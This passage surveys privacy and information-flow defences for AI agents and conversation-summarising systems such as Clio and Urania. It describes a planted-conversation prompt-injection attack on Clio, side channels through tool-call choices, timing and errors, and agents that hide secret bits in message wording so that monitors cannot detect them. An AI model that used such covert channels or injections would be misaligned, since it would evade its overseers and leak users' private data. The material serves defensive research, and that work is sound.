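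Shim and colleagues also prove that protected information cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The proof is useful because it locates the risk in the checker, but it does not establish how often the checker will be wrong. They name paraphrase as the checker's main weakness, since it can miss a secret that is reworded or placed inside a longer sentence. In one test, the system released a health detail because nobody had registered it as protected, so the checker had nothing to compare it with.

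### Can the checker approve a useful summary?

FlowSeal calls its checker a declassifier, but the checker's instructions allow a SAFE verdict only if the text contains nothing derivable from a protected record. It must block any text that "reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases, summarizes" one. A checker that follows these instructions must therefore block "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday", which summarises an invoice, and every acceptable summary of Ana Ruiz's note, including "a patient has lupus".

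The rule is close to noninterference, with a model's opinion in place of a proof. It can approve only text that never needed a confidentiality label. This makes it useful against label creep, since an assistant that has read one diagnosis can still write to strangers about other things. In the paper's example of a good release, the ex-wife asks for general advice on supporting a co-parent's mental health, and the assistant's reply mentions no diagnosis.

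FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best earlier defence, but the researchers wrote those tasks so that none required sensitive information. In another test, sharing the records was the right outcome and their owner would consent if asked. FlowSeal disclosed 32.7% of what it should have, while four other defences disclosed between 61.0% and 85.6%. FlowSeal also asked the owner for consent less often. Consent applies to whole records, so it can't be used to release only the useful part of one.

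The gateway could instead list the approved facts and ask the model whether the text reveals anything beyond them, rather than whether the text is unrelated to the note. This would be delimited release with a model's judgement instead of a proof, and it could approve "a woman in her thirties has lupus with kidney damage". But this judgement is harder to make. Spotting any trace of a diagnosis in a reply about parenting is fairly easy, whereas deciding whether "small town" narrows down the patient's identity too far depends on what the recipient can look up. The checker also still could not recognise information encoded in the choice of words.

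Attackers can also target the checker. FlowSeal keeps the outsider's messages away from it, but the checker reads the protected records, many of which are written by outsiders. A hostile referral letter could contain instructions for the checker as easily as for the writer. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection outside their threat model. An attack on the layered filters of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising large numbers of conversations, suggests that adding more filters of the same kind may not help much.

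### Estimating what an output depends on

FlowSeal's checker compares texts, while another approach examines the model's internals to estimate which inputs the model used. This approach also aims to remove needless labels, so that a message about the weather doesn't carry the label of an invoice the agent happened to read.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether a language model's output used a given input by measuring attention, the weight that the model gives to each earlier token as it produces a new one. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that, in a standard model, a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention to that input. But heavy attention doesn't mean that the model used the input, since models also attend to things like punctuation that have no effect on the answer. Sightline therefore records how much attention each part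 of the model gives to an input, and a simple statistical classifier, trained on labelled examples, turns the record into a score. If the score is low, the output probably didn't use the input, and the system drops the input's label.

The threshold for "low" comes from a method called conformal prediction. The researchers collect n independent examples in which the output did use the input, and choose a target miss rate α. They set the threshold at the k-th lowest score among these examples, where

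k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

and the brackets mean rounding down. If a new example comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It therefore falls below the threshold with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α. With 999 examples and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 50th lowest score, and the chance of a miss is at most 50 in 1,000.

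The test used an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while it faced injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. With a target of 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the needless labels and missed 3.9% of the real dependencies, averaged over episodes. The best of seven other methods removed 38.3% of the needless labels. On calls to language models in ordinary software, Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, while asking a large model about each input took about 13 seconds.

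The benefit depends on how many labels are needless. In that software, only 12% to 14% of the inputs were not used in the output, so removing half of the needless labels frees about one input in fifteen. Sightline, like FlowSeal's checker, cannot approve a summary of the protected data. For example, a sentence about Ana Ruiz's lupus depends on her note, so a correct estimate keeps the label.

### Why a miss rate is no guarantee against an attacker

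The prompt defence that FlowSeal outperformed came from an automated search in which attacks and defences took turns to improve. Attacks from that search leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of the secrets. Shim and colleagues then studied how the defence worked and devised three attacks that avoid its trigger, which leaked 43.8% to 75.6%. FlowSeal's own rates come from attacks that nobody designed to defeat its checker. Its developers suggest that such an attack could split a secret across several messages that each look harmless.

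The mathematical basis for Sightline's 3.9% depends on new cases resembling the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker has good reason to produce cases that don't. Xu and colleagues prove in the *Sightline* paper that an answer can depend on an input even when the model gives that input very little attention. In their example, an input receives about two billionths of the model's attention, yet changing its value would change the answer. None of the 11,746 real dependencies in their data was this extreme. Ordinary programs are unlikely to contain such cases, but an attacker could search for them.

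Sightline may also miss encoded data, because its training examples count an output as using an input only if the output *visibly* reflects it. Three language models made those judgments by reading the prompt and the output. If a harmless-looking sentence secretly encoded a patient's name, they would probably mark it as independent of the name. Sightline would then have learned to leave such leaks unlabeled, even though they most need a label.

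Repetition makes matters worse even for an attacker with no special skill. Suppose each attempt has a 3.9% chance of slipping through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.961²⁰ ≈ 55%.

In the agent test, Sightline kept the labels that an integrity policy needed to stop all 34 attack calls. But this result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%, and the attacks came from a benchmark that predates Sightline, so they weren't designed to defeat it.

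Mistakes of this kind do less harm in an earlier system, *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025). RTBAS also uses either a model's judgement or attention to decide which parts of the conversation matter for the next step, but it hides the other parts before the model writes its next message or tool call. If it wrongly hides an invoice, the agent may do its job badly, but the agent cannot copy the account number from text it doesn't have. Only the choice of what to hide can still reveal a little information. Sightline makes its estimate after the model has read everything, so a wrong estimate can remove the label from a message that contains the number. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies and lost less than 2% of task performance.

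The same order suits a summary. If trusted code first removes the name, town, job and clinic from Ana Ruiz's note, the model that writes the summary will not reveal them even if it is faulty or hostile. The designer still has to rely on the model to protect the free text that remains.

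## Summaries drawn from many people's records

A hospital could rely less on a model to treat Ana Ruiz's note carefully if it released only summaries of many notes at once. A summary such as "Patients in this group asked about treatments for lupus" could describe hundreds of people, and it would not normally include her name, town or job. AI companies study their users in a similar way. Their systems group similar conversations into clusters and show analysts a short description of each cluster instead of the conversations.

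Systems that summarize many people's records usually release a cluster only if it has a minimum number of members. This resembles k-anonymity, an older rule for publishing databases, which requires each person's record to look the same as those of at least k − 1 others. If the minimum is 50, a recipient who knows that a particular person is in a cluster should not be able to tell which details are theirs.

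A minimum size does not protect a fact that all the members share. If a cluster consists of 50 patients with HIV, anyone who knows that a colleague is in it learns the diagnosis. The minimum also fails if an attacker supplies most of the members. Suppose a company publishes average salaries only for groups of at least 50 people, and an attacker adds 49 invented employees, each earning $50,000, to a group with one real employee. If the published average is $51,000, the real salary is

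50 × $51,000 − 49 × $50,000 = $100,000.

A summary in words would normally hide the real employee, because a model summarizing the common theme would write that the group earns about $50,000. To exploit such a summary, an attacker also has to make the model mention the outlier.

### Summaries that quote

Some summaries expose individual people's data without any attack. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, generated 3,000 artificial conversations, planted recognisable strings such as email addresses in many of them, and sorted the conversations into 54 clusters. When the summaries quoted typical conversations, they revealed at least one planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Only about 3% of the planted strings appeared in the summaries, but with real data even that rate would expose some people's details.

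Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations, and deleted any text that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode or a planted string. No planted strings got through, but 22 clusters went unpublished. This result is weaker than it looks, because the filter had patterns for the planted strings and the test counted only exact copies. A description such as "the developer from Palo Alto who launched a startup in January" would have passed. Mehta also warns that the minimum applies to conversations, not people, so a single user could fill a cluster.

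### How Clio works

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, has more safeguards and does not quote conversations by design. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, judged that formal guarantees were difficult to apply to rich text, so they combined several imperfect protections:

1. **Facet extraction.** A small model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, in a sentence or two. Its instructions tell it to omit names and other identifying information. The answer is called a facet.
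2. **Clustering.** Software turns each facet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm, k-means, puts facets with similar numbers in the same cluster.
3. **Minimum size.** Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Cluster summary.** A larger model reads a sample of the cluster's facets, along with some from other clusters for contrast. It then writes a title and a two-sentence description, again with instructions to leave out private information.
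5. **Audit.** A model rates each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that fail.

Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that the minimum-size thresholds require each insight to represent "a meaningful diversity of users". For safety investigations, Anthropic turns them off, along with the audit, and can trace results back to accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff see those results.

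In a test on 5,000 conversations, the auditing model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the facets and none of the cluster descriptions. In a second test, the auditor correctly judged 98% of 1,237 descriptions. The researchers made the private examples by adding invented details, such as names and addresses, to harmless descriptions. This second test therefore measured how well the auditor spots ordinary identifying details, not details that an attacker has chosen to get past it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that private information could survive several stages if every stage missed the same things, but they did not consider planted conversations as a threat to privacy.

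### The CLIOPATRA attack

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, March 2026) tested what an attacker could learn by planting conversations in a local copy of Clio. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted the paper. The test data combined 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI assistants, with 100 artificial medical chats, which the researchers targeted one at a time. Each medical chat mentioned an age, a gender, some symptoms and one of 47 diseases. The attacker knew the age, gender, one symptom and the list of possible diseases, and wanted to find out which disease the person had.

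If Clio's minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations about a patient who fits the facts the attacker already knows. These contain hidden instructions for the extraction model to pass the planted text on unchanged, and for the summarising model to include the medical history of everyone in the cluster. If the real conversation joins the planted ones, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio releases its description. If it doesn't, Clio normally drops the cluster as too small. The minimum size therefore helps the attacker, because a published description of such a patient suggests that the real conversation is in the cluster.

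The researchers ran Clio with four families of models. In the table, an attacker who finds no disease in the descriptions either guesses from the known facts or declines to answer.

| Models running Clio | Real chat joins the planted ones | Correct disease, with guesses allowed | Attacker declines to answer | Answers correct when given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 35% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 81% | 100% |
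| LLaMA | 52% | 37% | 80% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 83% | 100% |

Guessing without Clio's output was right 22% of the time, so some of the successes in the third column did not depend on Clio. The cautious attacker gives a better measure of what leaked. With Claude models, this attacker named a disease for 17 of the 100 people and was right every time. In these runs, the attacker searched the descriptions for matching words. An attacker did better by having a language model read the descriptions and guess where necessary, succeeding 39% of the time with Claude and 81% with Qwen.

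The attack depends on facet extraction leaving in the real person's disease, and the attacker does not control whether it does. Claude Haiku 3, the extraction model in the Claude version, left the disease in 49 of the 100 facets and the gender in 53. It is an old model, and a newer one might remove more. But Clio's instructions list names, places and contact details as examples of private information, and a model could reasonably treat a disease without a name as non-identifying.

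Annamalai and colleagues reply that Tamkin and colleagues promised much broader privacy than those examples suggest. Annamalai's team also attacked 100 programming chats that each contained a company name and a secret access key, and recovered 56 of the keys. These targets were unusually easy because the artificial users had asked for the key to appear exactly as written.

The main experiments left out Clio's audit, which the researchers tested separately with an attacker who knew five symptoms. Across the four model families, 163 descriptions revealed the target's disease. The auditor flagged none of them, even when the researchers used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave more than half of them the top rating of 5. Its rationale was that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. Like a model that checks a single summary, it had no information about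 what the recipient already knew.

Human reviewers might notice a cluster about one patient, so another version of the attack disguises the description as an ordinary request on a different subject, with the disease worked into it. With Claude models, the attacker still learned the disease of 25 people in 100, compared with 26 without the disguise.

Larger datasets gave much better protection, because the real conversation had more clusters to join. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker extracted the disease of 26% of people when the dataset held 1,000 chats, 8% at 10,000 and 2% at 100,000. Two people in 100 are too few to estimate the last rate reliably. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few extractions made with certainty are a serious breach, because a privacy system has to protect every user, including unusual ones.

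Such attacks may not require free text. OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. An attacker could not make the system write out a disease, but planted conversations could help a rare category reach the 100-user threshold. The researchers suggest this possible weakness but have not tested it.

### Anthropic's response and the Imperial College audit

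Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack. They say the company acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was considering better filtering and restrictions on access to Clio. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot that widened access. According to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each used Clio to study roughly 250,000 conversations without seeing the conversations themselves. Anthropic also published the cluster descriptions.

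Before publication, Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster description, and a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the laboratory identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description reused some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies.

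Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". An outsider would not know the researchers' question or which dates the study would cover. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling and get past automated and human review.

Sampling is an obstacle for an attacker who plants conversations. If a study samples one conversation in 100, the attacker would have to plant about 4,900 to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1% chance of being sampled. Planting too many also lowers the attacker's chances, because the summarising model reads only some of a large cluster. If it reads 50 facets from a cluster with 1,000 planted conversations and one real one, the real one has about a 5% chance of being included.

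Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit assumed the wrong attacker. A researcher in the programme, or someone the researcher knows, could learn the study's design in advance and plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic's threat model covers outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who design malicious studies, but not this combination. The Imperial College team received finished descriptions, so it could not plant conversations. Its result is good evidence that people who only read the published clusters would struggle to identify anyone, but the team did not test the attack in *CLIOPATRA*.

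In *Research highlight*, the privacy specialist Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted, notes that researchers have known for decades that k-anonymity fails against attackers who add their own records. He still thought Clio might not need a formal guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. That reason does not apply to the descriptions Anthropic published in August.

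### How Urania obtains a guarantee

Google's Urania does have a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, achieve differential privacy, which here means that adding or removing one conversation barely changes the probability of any set of descriptions. The model that writes the descriptions never sees a conversation. It works from keywords, which Urania selects as follows:

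1. Software turns each conversation into a list of numbers, much as in Clio.
2. A clustering algorithm calculates the centre of each cluster with random noise, so that no single conversation has much influence on it. Each conversation goes to the nearest centre, and Urania keeps these assignments secret.
3. Urania adds noise to the number of conversations in each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy count is too low.
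4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
5. Urania counts how often the model chose each keyword, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest totals.
6. A model writes the description from those keywords alone.

One conversation can change at most five keyword counts, each by one, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. This holds even if an injection has hijacked the model that chooses the keywords, because the model can still choose only five from the list. If a cluster contains one real patient's conversation and 49 planted ones, and the keyword list includes diseases, the real conversation adds one to the count for the patient's disease. With a privacy parameter ε of 1 for this step, the noise added to each count averages about 5 in magnitude,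 so a disease that nobody mentioned could easily end up with a higher count.

The last step, writing the summary, adds no leakage because the model that does it never sees the conversations. In the Urania-style system described in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), that model receives only the chosen keywords and the noisy size of the cluster, so any name it adds is invented.

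The privacy parameters of the separate steps add up:

ε = ε(clustering) + ε(cluster sizes) + ε(keyword counts).

The full guarantee also allows a small extra probability δ, which comes from the clustering step. Adding clusters does not increase the total privacy loss, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster. If Urania builds the keyword list from private conversations, that step uses its own share of ε.

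### What the guarantee costs

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public set of chats. They measured how many of the Clio-like system's topics Urania also found. The totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | no noise | no guarantee | 91% |
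| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the loosest and the strictest private settings. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the noisy clustering, which produced fewer usable centres and put some of them where there were no conversations. Even the strictest setting is not very strict, because a total ε of 5 lets one conversation change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 148.

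Urania did better on description quality than on coverage. A language model acting as judge preferred its descriptions to those from the Clio-like system in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But when the judge scored the descriptions separately, from 1 to 5, on how well they described individual conversations, both systems averaged below 1.4.

With more data, the guarantee can be much stronger. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…*, used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini. They report a total ε of at most 0.04 for their aggregate statistics. At that setting, the noise on even a single count averages about 25, which is half of a count of 50 but only 0.25% of a count of 10,000. They also dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The remaining statistics are broad, such as the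 share of conversations in a cluster in which users ask to remove an object from a picture.

Keywords and cluster descriptions also don't show how facts are related. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, give the example of an analyst who wants to learn from a medical dataset which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. Their system instead releases an artificial table that preserves such relationships under differential privacy. On WildChat, its accuracy on questions with definite answers was on average 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. The analyst has to decide beforehand what kinds of question the table should answer.

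Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately. For someone who has discussed an illness in ten conversations, the guarantee has ten times the ε, which may give them no real protection. Liu and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to all of a user's conversations for future work.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania in the worst case, where its keywords were a list of possible diseases. At ε = 25, the attacker's answers were right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, because the noise often put the wrong disease in the description. At ε = 50, they were right 58% to 100% of the time. Differential privacy with a very large ε can therefore allow much the same leak as Clio. Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both *Urania* and *CLIOPATRA*, so this comparison is not independent.

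### Why this does not work for one invoice

When an agent has to route a single invoice, there are no other records to mask it, which is the usual difficulty with applying differential privacy to one record. If Urania processed the invoice alone, the cluster would usually be too small to release. If noise pushed the cluster's count over the threshold, each of the invoice's five keywords would get one vote, but noise would be added to the votes for all 200 or so possible keywords, so the description would be close to random.

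Adding 9,999 other invoices would make differential privacy workable, but the summary would then describe the whole batch. An agent could use it to estimate how many invoices are overdue and plan the week's payments, but not to decide whether vendor A's invoice should go to a director. Chen and colleagues exclude questions about individual records from their system for this reason, calling them "inherently less compatible with privacy".

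## Signals that escape outside the summary

A limit on a summary protects a secret only if the recipient sees nothing else that depends on the secret. Suppose a gateway may answer yes or no when an agent asks whether a patient is free on Tuesday. If the gateway also returns one of four error codes, and the agent can distinguish three different delays, the agent can see 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 possible combinations. The whole exchange can carry log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, although the answer carries only one.

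Security researchers call these extra signals side channels. An agent system has many of them:

| Signal | How it can reveal protected data | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and refusals | An error message quotes the line of an invoice that a program could not read | Use a few fixed messages |
| Length | An encrypted "yes" is one character longer than an encrypted "no" | Pad every answer to the same length |
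| Timing | A search takes longer if the patient has a long record | Reply after a fixed delay |
| Choice and order of tool calls | The agent contacts a cancer clinic only if the patient has cancer | Fix the calls before reading the record |
| Metadata | The stored file has the type "oncology report" | Use neutral type names |
| Reasoning traces | A model copies an account number into its working notes | Keep the notes inside the trusted component |

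Errors are especially hard to control in a shell, the command line through which many agents run programs, because nobody can reliably predict what a command will do or print. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) monitors which files and network sources a command reads while it runs. It gives the command's output and error messages the combined label of everything the command read, so an error from a command that opened a confidential file is also labeled confidential.

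FLOWSH checks the same label before each network request. Once a command has read a confidential file, the system by default blocks requests to any destination not cleared for that file, even if the request contains none of the file's text. This default is cautious, but it stops a command from signalling a secret by choosing which website to contact. A person can approve an exception.

### What the choice of tool reveals

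An agent can leak a diagnosis without copying a word of the medical record. Suppose it reads the record and then takes one of two branches:

- If the patient has cancer, it calls a tool that fetches waiting times from a cancer clinic's website.
- Otherwise, it calls a tool that fetches waiting times from a family doctor's website.

If an agent chooses which site to contact based on the diagnosis in a medical record, anyone who can see which site it contacts can learn the diagnosis, even if the call includes nothing from the record. This is an implicit flow, in which the secret influences what the agent does next. Copying the diagnosis into an email would be an explicit flow.

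The property that Costa and colleagues prove for their label-tracking system, explicit secrecy, covers only explicit flows. Write d for all the data that the tools store, including public logs, and write d₁ =_L d₂ if two versions of that data have the same public part. Take any sequence of steps that the agent might follow, and let g be its effect on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires

d₁ =_L d₂ ⟹ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

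A sequence that copies the medical record to a public page violates this condition, because the page would differ between patients. Each branch of the waiting-time example satisfies it, because a visit to either the cancer clinic's site or the family doctor's site adds the same line to that site's log whatever the record contains.

Explicit secrecy never compares the two branches with each other, but noninterference does. If the agent follows g₁ when the data is d₁ and g₂ when it is d₂, noninterference requires

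d₁ =_L d₂ ⟹ g₁(d₁) =_L g₂(d₂).

The example fails this test, because only the patient with cancer causes an entry in the clinic's log.

In ordinary software, a compiler can often catch such leaks. *Filament* (2026), which adds information-flow labels to the programming language Rust, gives the example of a program that counts the times when Alice and Bob are both free. The program never copies a calendar entry into the counter, but it increases the counter only when both calendars are empty. Filament therefore gives the branch a label that combines Alice's restrictions with Bob's. If the counter's label covers only Alice's restrictions, the compiler rejects the program.

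A language model's decision has no such visible branch, so once the model has read a secret, any later tool call may depend on it. Noninterference would rule out both waiting-time lookups, and Costa and colleagues settled for explicit secrecy to avoid such restrictions. They point out that the designers of web browsers and of TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, made the same compromise.

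Letting observers see only the names of the tools an agent calls is a reasonable compromise when an honest planner makes a few routine calls, but a hijacked planner could exploit it. With 16 tools to choose from, an agent can make five calls in 16⁵ = 1,048,576 different sequences, which is enough to encode any six-digit code.

Hiding the record from the planner limits what the planner's choices can leak. If the planner has seen only a yes/no answer about the record, its choices can reveal at most one bit about the record, however many calls it makes. This follows from the data-processing inequality and assumes that nothing else the planner sees, such as an error or a delay, depends on the record.

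### Loops, errors and delays

Similar leaks can occur in the programs that CaMeL's planner writes. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe three.

A program can leak a secret number by requesting the same harmless web page that many times in a loop, because the website's owner can count the requests in the access log. Tallam and Miller suggest capping such loops, requiring confirmation for calls that change anything, or combining the requests into one. Combining them works only if the size of the combined request doesn't reveal the number.

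An error can reveal one bit each time the program runs. Suppose a program fails only if an account balance is below $1,000. An observer who sees the failure learns that the balance is low, even if the error message is blank. The proposed fix is to return success and failure in the same form and make both branches take the same steps and the same time.

The third leak is through timing. A program could reveal a secret number by waiting that many seconds. Even differences of less than a millisecond can reveal encryption keys, as the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed in work that Tallam and Miller cite. Tallam and Miller recommend making sensitive operations always take as long as the slowest case, or adding random delays. Fixed times give stronger protection, since an attacker who can repeat the operation can average out random delays, but they slow down requests that would otherwise finish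 sooner. Tallam and Miller do not test any of these fixes against an attack.

### Refusals, token numbers and metadata

Some channels, such as refusal messages, are easy to close. When SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid's gateway system, refuses an action, it sends the agent a message from a fixed set of templates. The message contains a broad category of action, a reason code and a safe next step, such as saving a draft for approval. None of it comes from the protected data. The messages still help the agent. In a test on 50 tasks under attack, it completed 86% with this recovery system and 70% without it, and no attack succeeded in either case.

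Even when the wording of each message is fixed, the choice of message can leak information. For example, if SecureClaw answered a guessed reference ID with either "no such ID" or "not allowed", a hostile agent could learn which IDs exist. Ma and Schmid's proof therefore assumes that a failed attempt to open an ID produces only a generic denial.

Token numbers are a less obvious channel. SecureClaw's summaries replace email addresses and account numbers with numbered tokens such as EMAIL_REF_3. If the system reused the same token each time an address came up in a session, the agent could tell whether two emails came from the same person, even though neither summary contained an address.

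SecureClaw prevents this by restarting the numbering each time the agent reads something. Ma and Schmid's bound on the leak from several summaries depends on this reset, because the bound adds up the separate leaks and assumes that nothing else about the secrets carries over between reads. The summaries were identical in all six pairs of inputs that tested numbering across reads. However, the reset also keeps the agent from using the numbering to tell that two emails read separately have the same sender, which it may sometimes need to know.

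Metadata needs a separate check. In Ma and Schmid's proof for the version without summaries, the agent can see each item's ID, type and expiry time, along with policy decisions and refusal messages. The proof guarantees only that the agent learns almost nothing beyond these. It assumes that the type is not sensitive, so whoever names the types has to avoid labels such as "oncology report".

### Reasoning traces

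Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model inside the trusted component reads an invoice and produces a safe summary, its reasoning may still contain the account number. Anyone who can read that reasoning, including through debugging logs, learns more than the summary was meant to release.

In *Safer Reasoning Traces* (March 2026), Ahrend, Eder and colleagues tested six models on 11 types of invented personal data, such as names, phone numbers and credit card numbers. They put one item in the prompt and then asked the model for it, either directly or with a request to reason step by step. They ran each combination 100 times and counted a leak if the item reappeared in the reasoning or the answer.

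| Model | Leaks when asked directly | Leaks with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus | 45.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 56.5% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| Mixtral | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Average | 52.3% | 86.3% |

Some protections disappeared almost completely. Llama 3.3 repeated email addresses in 1% of direct requests but in every run with step-by-step reasoning.

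These rates are evidence that a change of prompt can get a model to repeat personal data it would otherwise withhold. They don't measure how often models leak data during ordinary work, because the prompts explicitly asked for the data. The step-by-step prompt also requested the item as a final answer, and the researchers counted leaks in the reasoning and the answer together. The models tested are now old.

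Filtering the traces worked well for some models and poorly for others. A filter using Claude Opus scored above 0.99 on output from Llama and Mixtral, on a scale where 1 is perfect and leaks of high-risk data count most. On DeepSeek-R1's output it scored 0.256, and no other filter scored above 0.637. Keeping the trace inside the trusted component is safer than filtering it for release.

### Rejected drafts

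An assistant can send text to an outside server without ever showing it to the user. Yuan and colleagues studied assistants in which a small model on the user's device reads a private document and a larger cloud model helps write the answer. The cloud model receives only a public view that the user has approved, such as the question without the document.

Some of these assistants produce text faster with speculative decoding, in which the small model drafts the next few tokens and the large cloud model accepts them up to the first one it rejects, which it replaces. Suppose a user asks whether a $5,000 transfer is possible. The small model, which has access to the bank statement, drafts "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it". The cloud model rejects the draft because it does not have the balance, and the user gets the answer "It depends on your balance". This answer does not reveal the balance,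 but the cloud provider has already received it in the draft. Removing the balance from the cloud model's prompt does not prevent this, because the small model writes the draft from the original statement.

To test for this leak, Yuan and colleagues hid a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents and asked for the code in half of them. With speculative decoding, no answer contained the code, but in 5 of the 48 sessions where they asked for it, the complete code reached the cloud in rejected drafts. This count is a minimum because it excludes drafts that contained only part of a code.

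Their system, ADLER, avoids the leak with a protocol called restart streaming:

1. The user's device sends the cloud the public view.
2. The cloud model streams its most likely continuation, along with the probabilities of the leading alternatives for each token.
3. The device chooses each token of the answer itself, using those probabilities and the private document.
4. As long as the device chooses the same tokens as the cloud, it sends nothing. At the first difference, or after a fixed number of tokens, it sends the answer so far, and the cloud continues from there.

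In the bank example, the cloud's continuation begins with "It" but the device selects "Yes". The cloud receives only the word "Yes", not a draft, a rejected token or the local model's probabilities.

Write X for the private document, V for the public view, R for the cloud's own random choices, Y for the answer and T for everything the cloud sees during the exchange. Yuan and colleagues prove that T is completely determined by V, R and Y, so that

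I(X; T | V, R, Y) = 0.

Someone who already knows the public view V, the cloud's random choices R and the answer learns nothing more about the document from the messages. The proof reconstructs the messages one at a time. Each message is the beginning of the answer, ending where the answer first differs from the cloud's latest continuation or where the fixed limit is reached. That continuation depends only on V, R and the earlier messages. The theorem holds even if the cloud is malicious and sends false probabilities.

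The researchers also reconstructed all 57,372 recorded exchanges in this way, and every reconstruction matched. In the test with hidden codes, ADLER never sent a code to the cloud except as part of an answer.

The answer itself can still leak protected data. When nothing limited what answers could reveal, 46 of the 48 answers to questions about the code contained the code, and the cloud received those answers. ADLER has a separate budget for what answers reveal. The theorem also excludes timing, so a cloud provider might learn something from how long the device takes to process a private document before replying. The protocol also needs features that commercial cloud services only partly offer, such as reporting the probabilities of alternative tokens.

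### What a monitor can establish

Recording every message would reveal a code sent in plain digits, but may miss information hidden in the choice of wording. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) asked what an auditor can prove from the messages alone. Their auditor knows the exact distribution of an honest agent's messages, but does not see which private record each message is based on.

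In one example, an agent reads an incident report and tells another agent which of 16 teams should handle it. The report also contains a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each message names the correct team and adds a 0 or a 1. An honest sender picks the added digit at random, while a leaking sender uses the secret bit. The honest messages reveal 4 bits about the report and the leaking ones reveal 5, but both senders produce each message equally often, so no test of the messages alone can distinguish them. An auditor who also knew the secret bit behind each message could identify the sender correctly three times in four from a single message.

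The researchers then tried a similar task with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The leaking sender generated up to 16 ordinary replies and sent one that signalled the secret bit under a publicly known rule. The receiver recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. The sender still routed 98.6% of incidents correctly, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender.

A second leaking sender chose its replies so that its messages had the same distribution as an honest sender's, and the receiver recovered 97.7% of its bits. The table shows how well monitors could detect each sender. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

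| Monitor | Sender that picks among its replies | Sender that preserves the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for unusual text, one message | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Knows how the first sender selects replies, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knows how the first sender selects replies, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Knows the signalling rule and the true secret bits, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

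Knowing the attack helps a monitor a lot against the first sender if the monitor can examine several messages together, but it hardly helps against the second. But if a sender signals the same bit in every round, a monitor that knows the signalling rule will notice within a few rounds.

Restricting the messages worked much better than monitoring them. Pandey and colleagues added trusted code that extracts the team from each message and replaces the message with a fixed string for that team, or with "REJECT" if it finds no valid team. The receiver makes the same decisions as before, but the wording can no longer carry hidden information. Recovery of the secret bit fell from 100% to 49.95%, which is no better than guessing.

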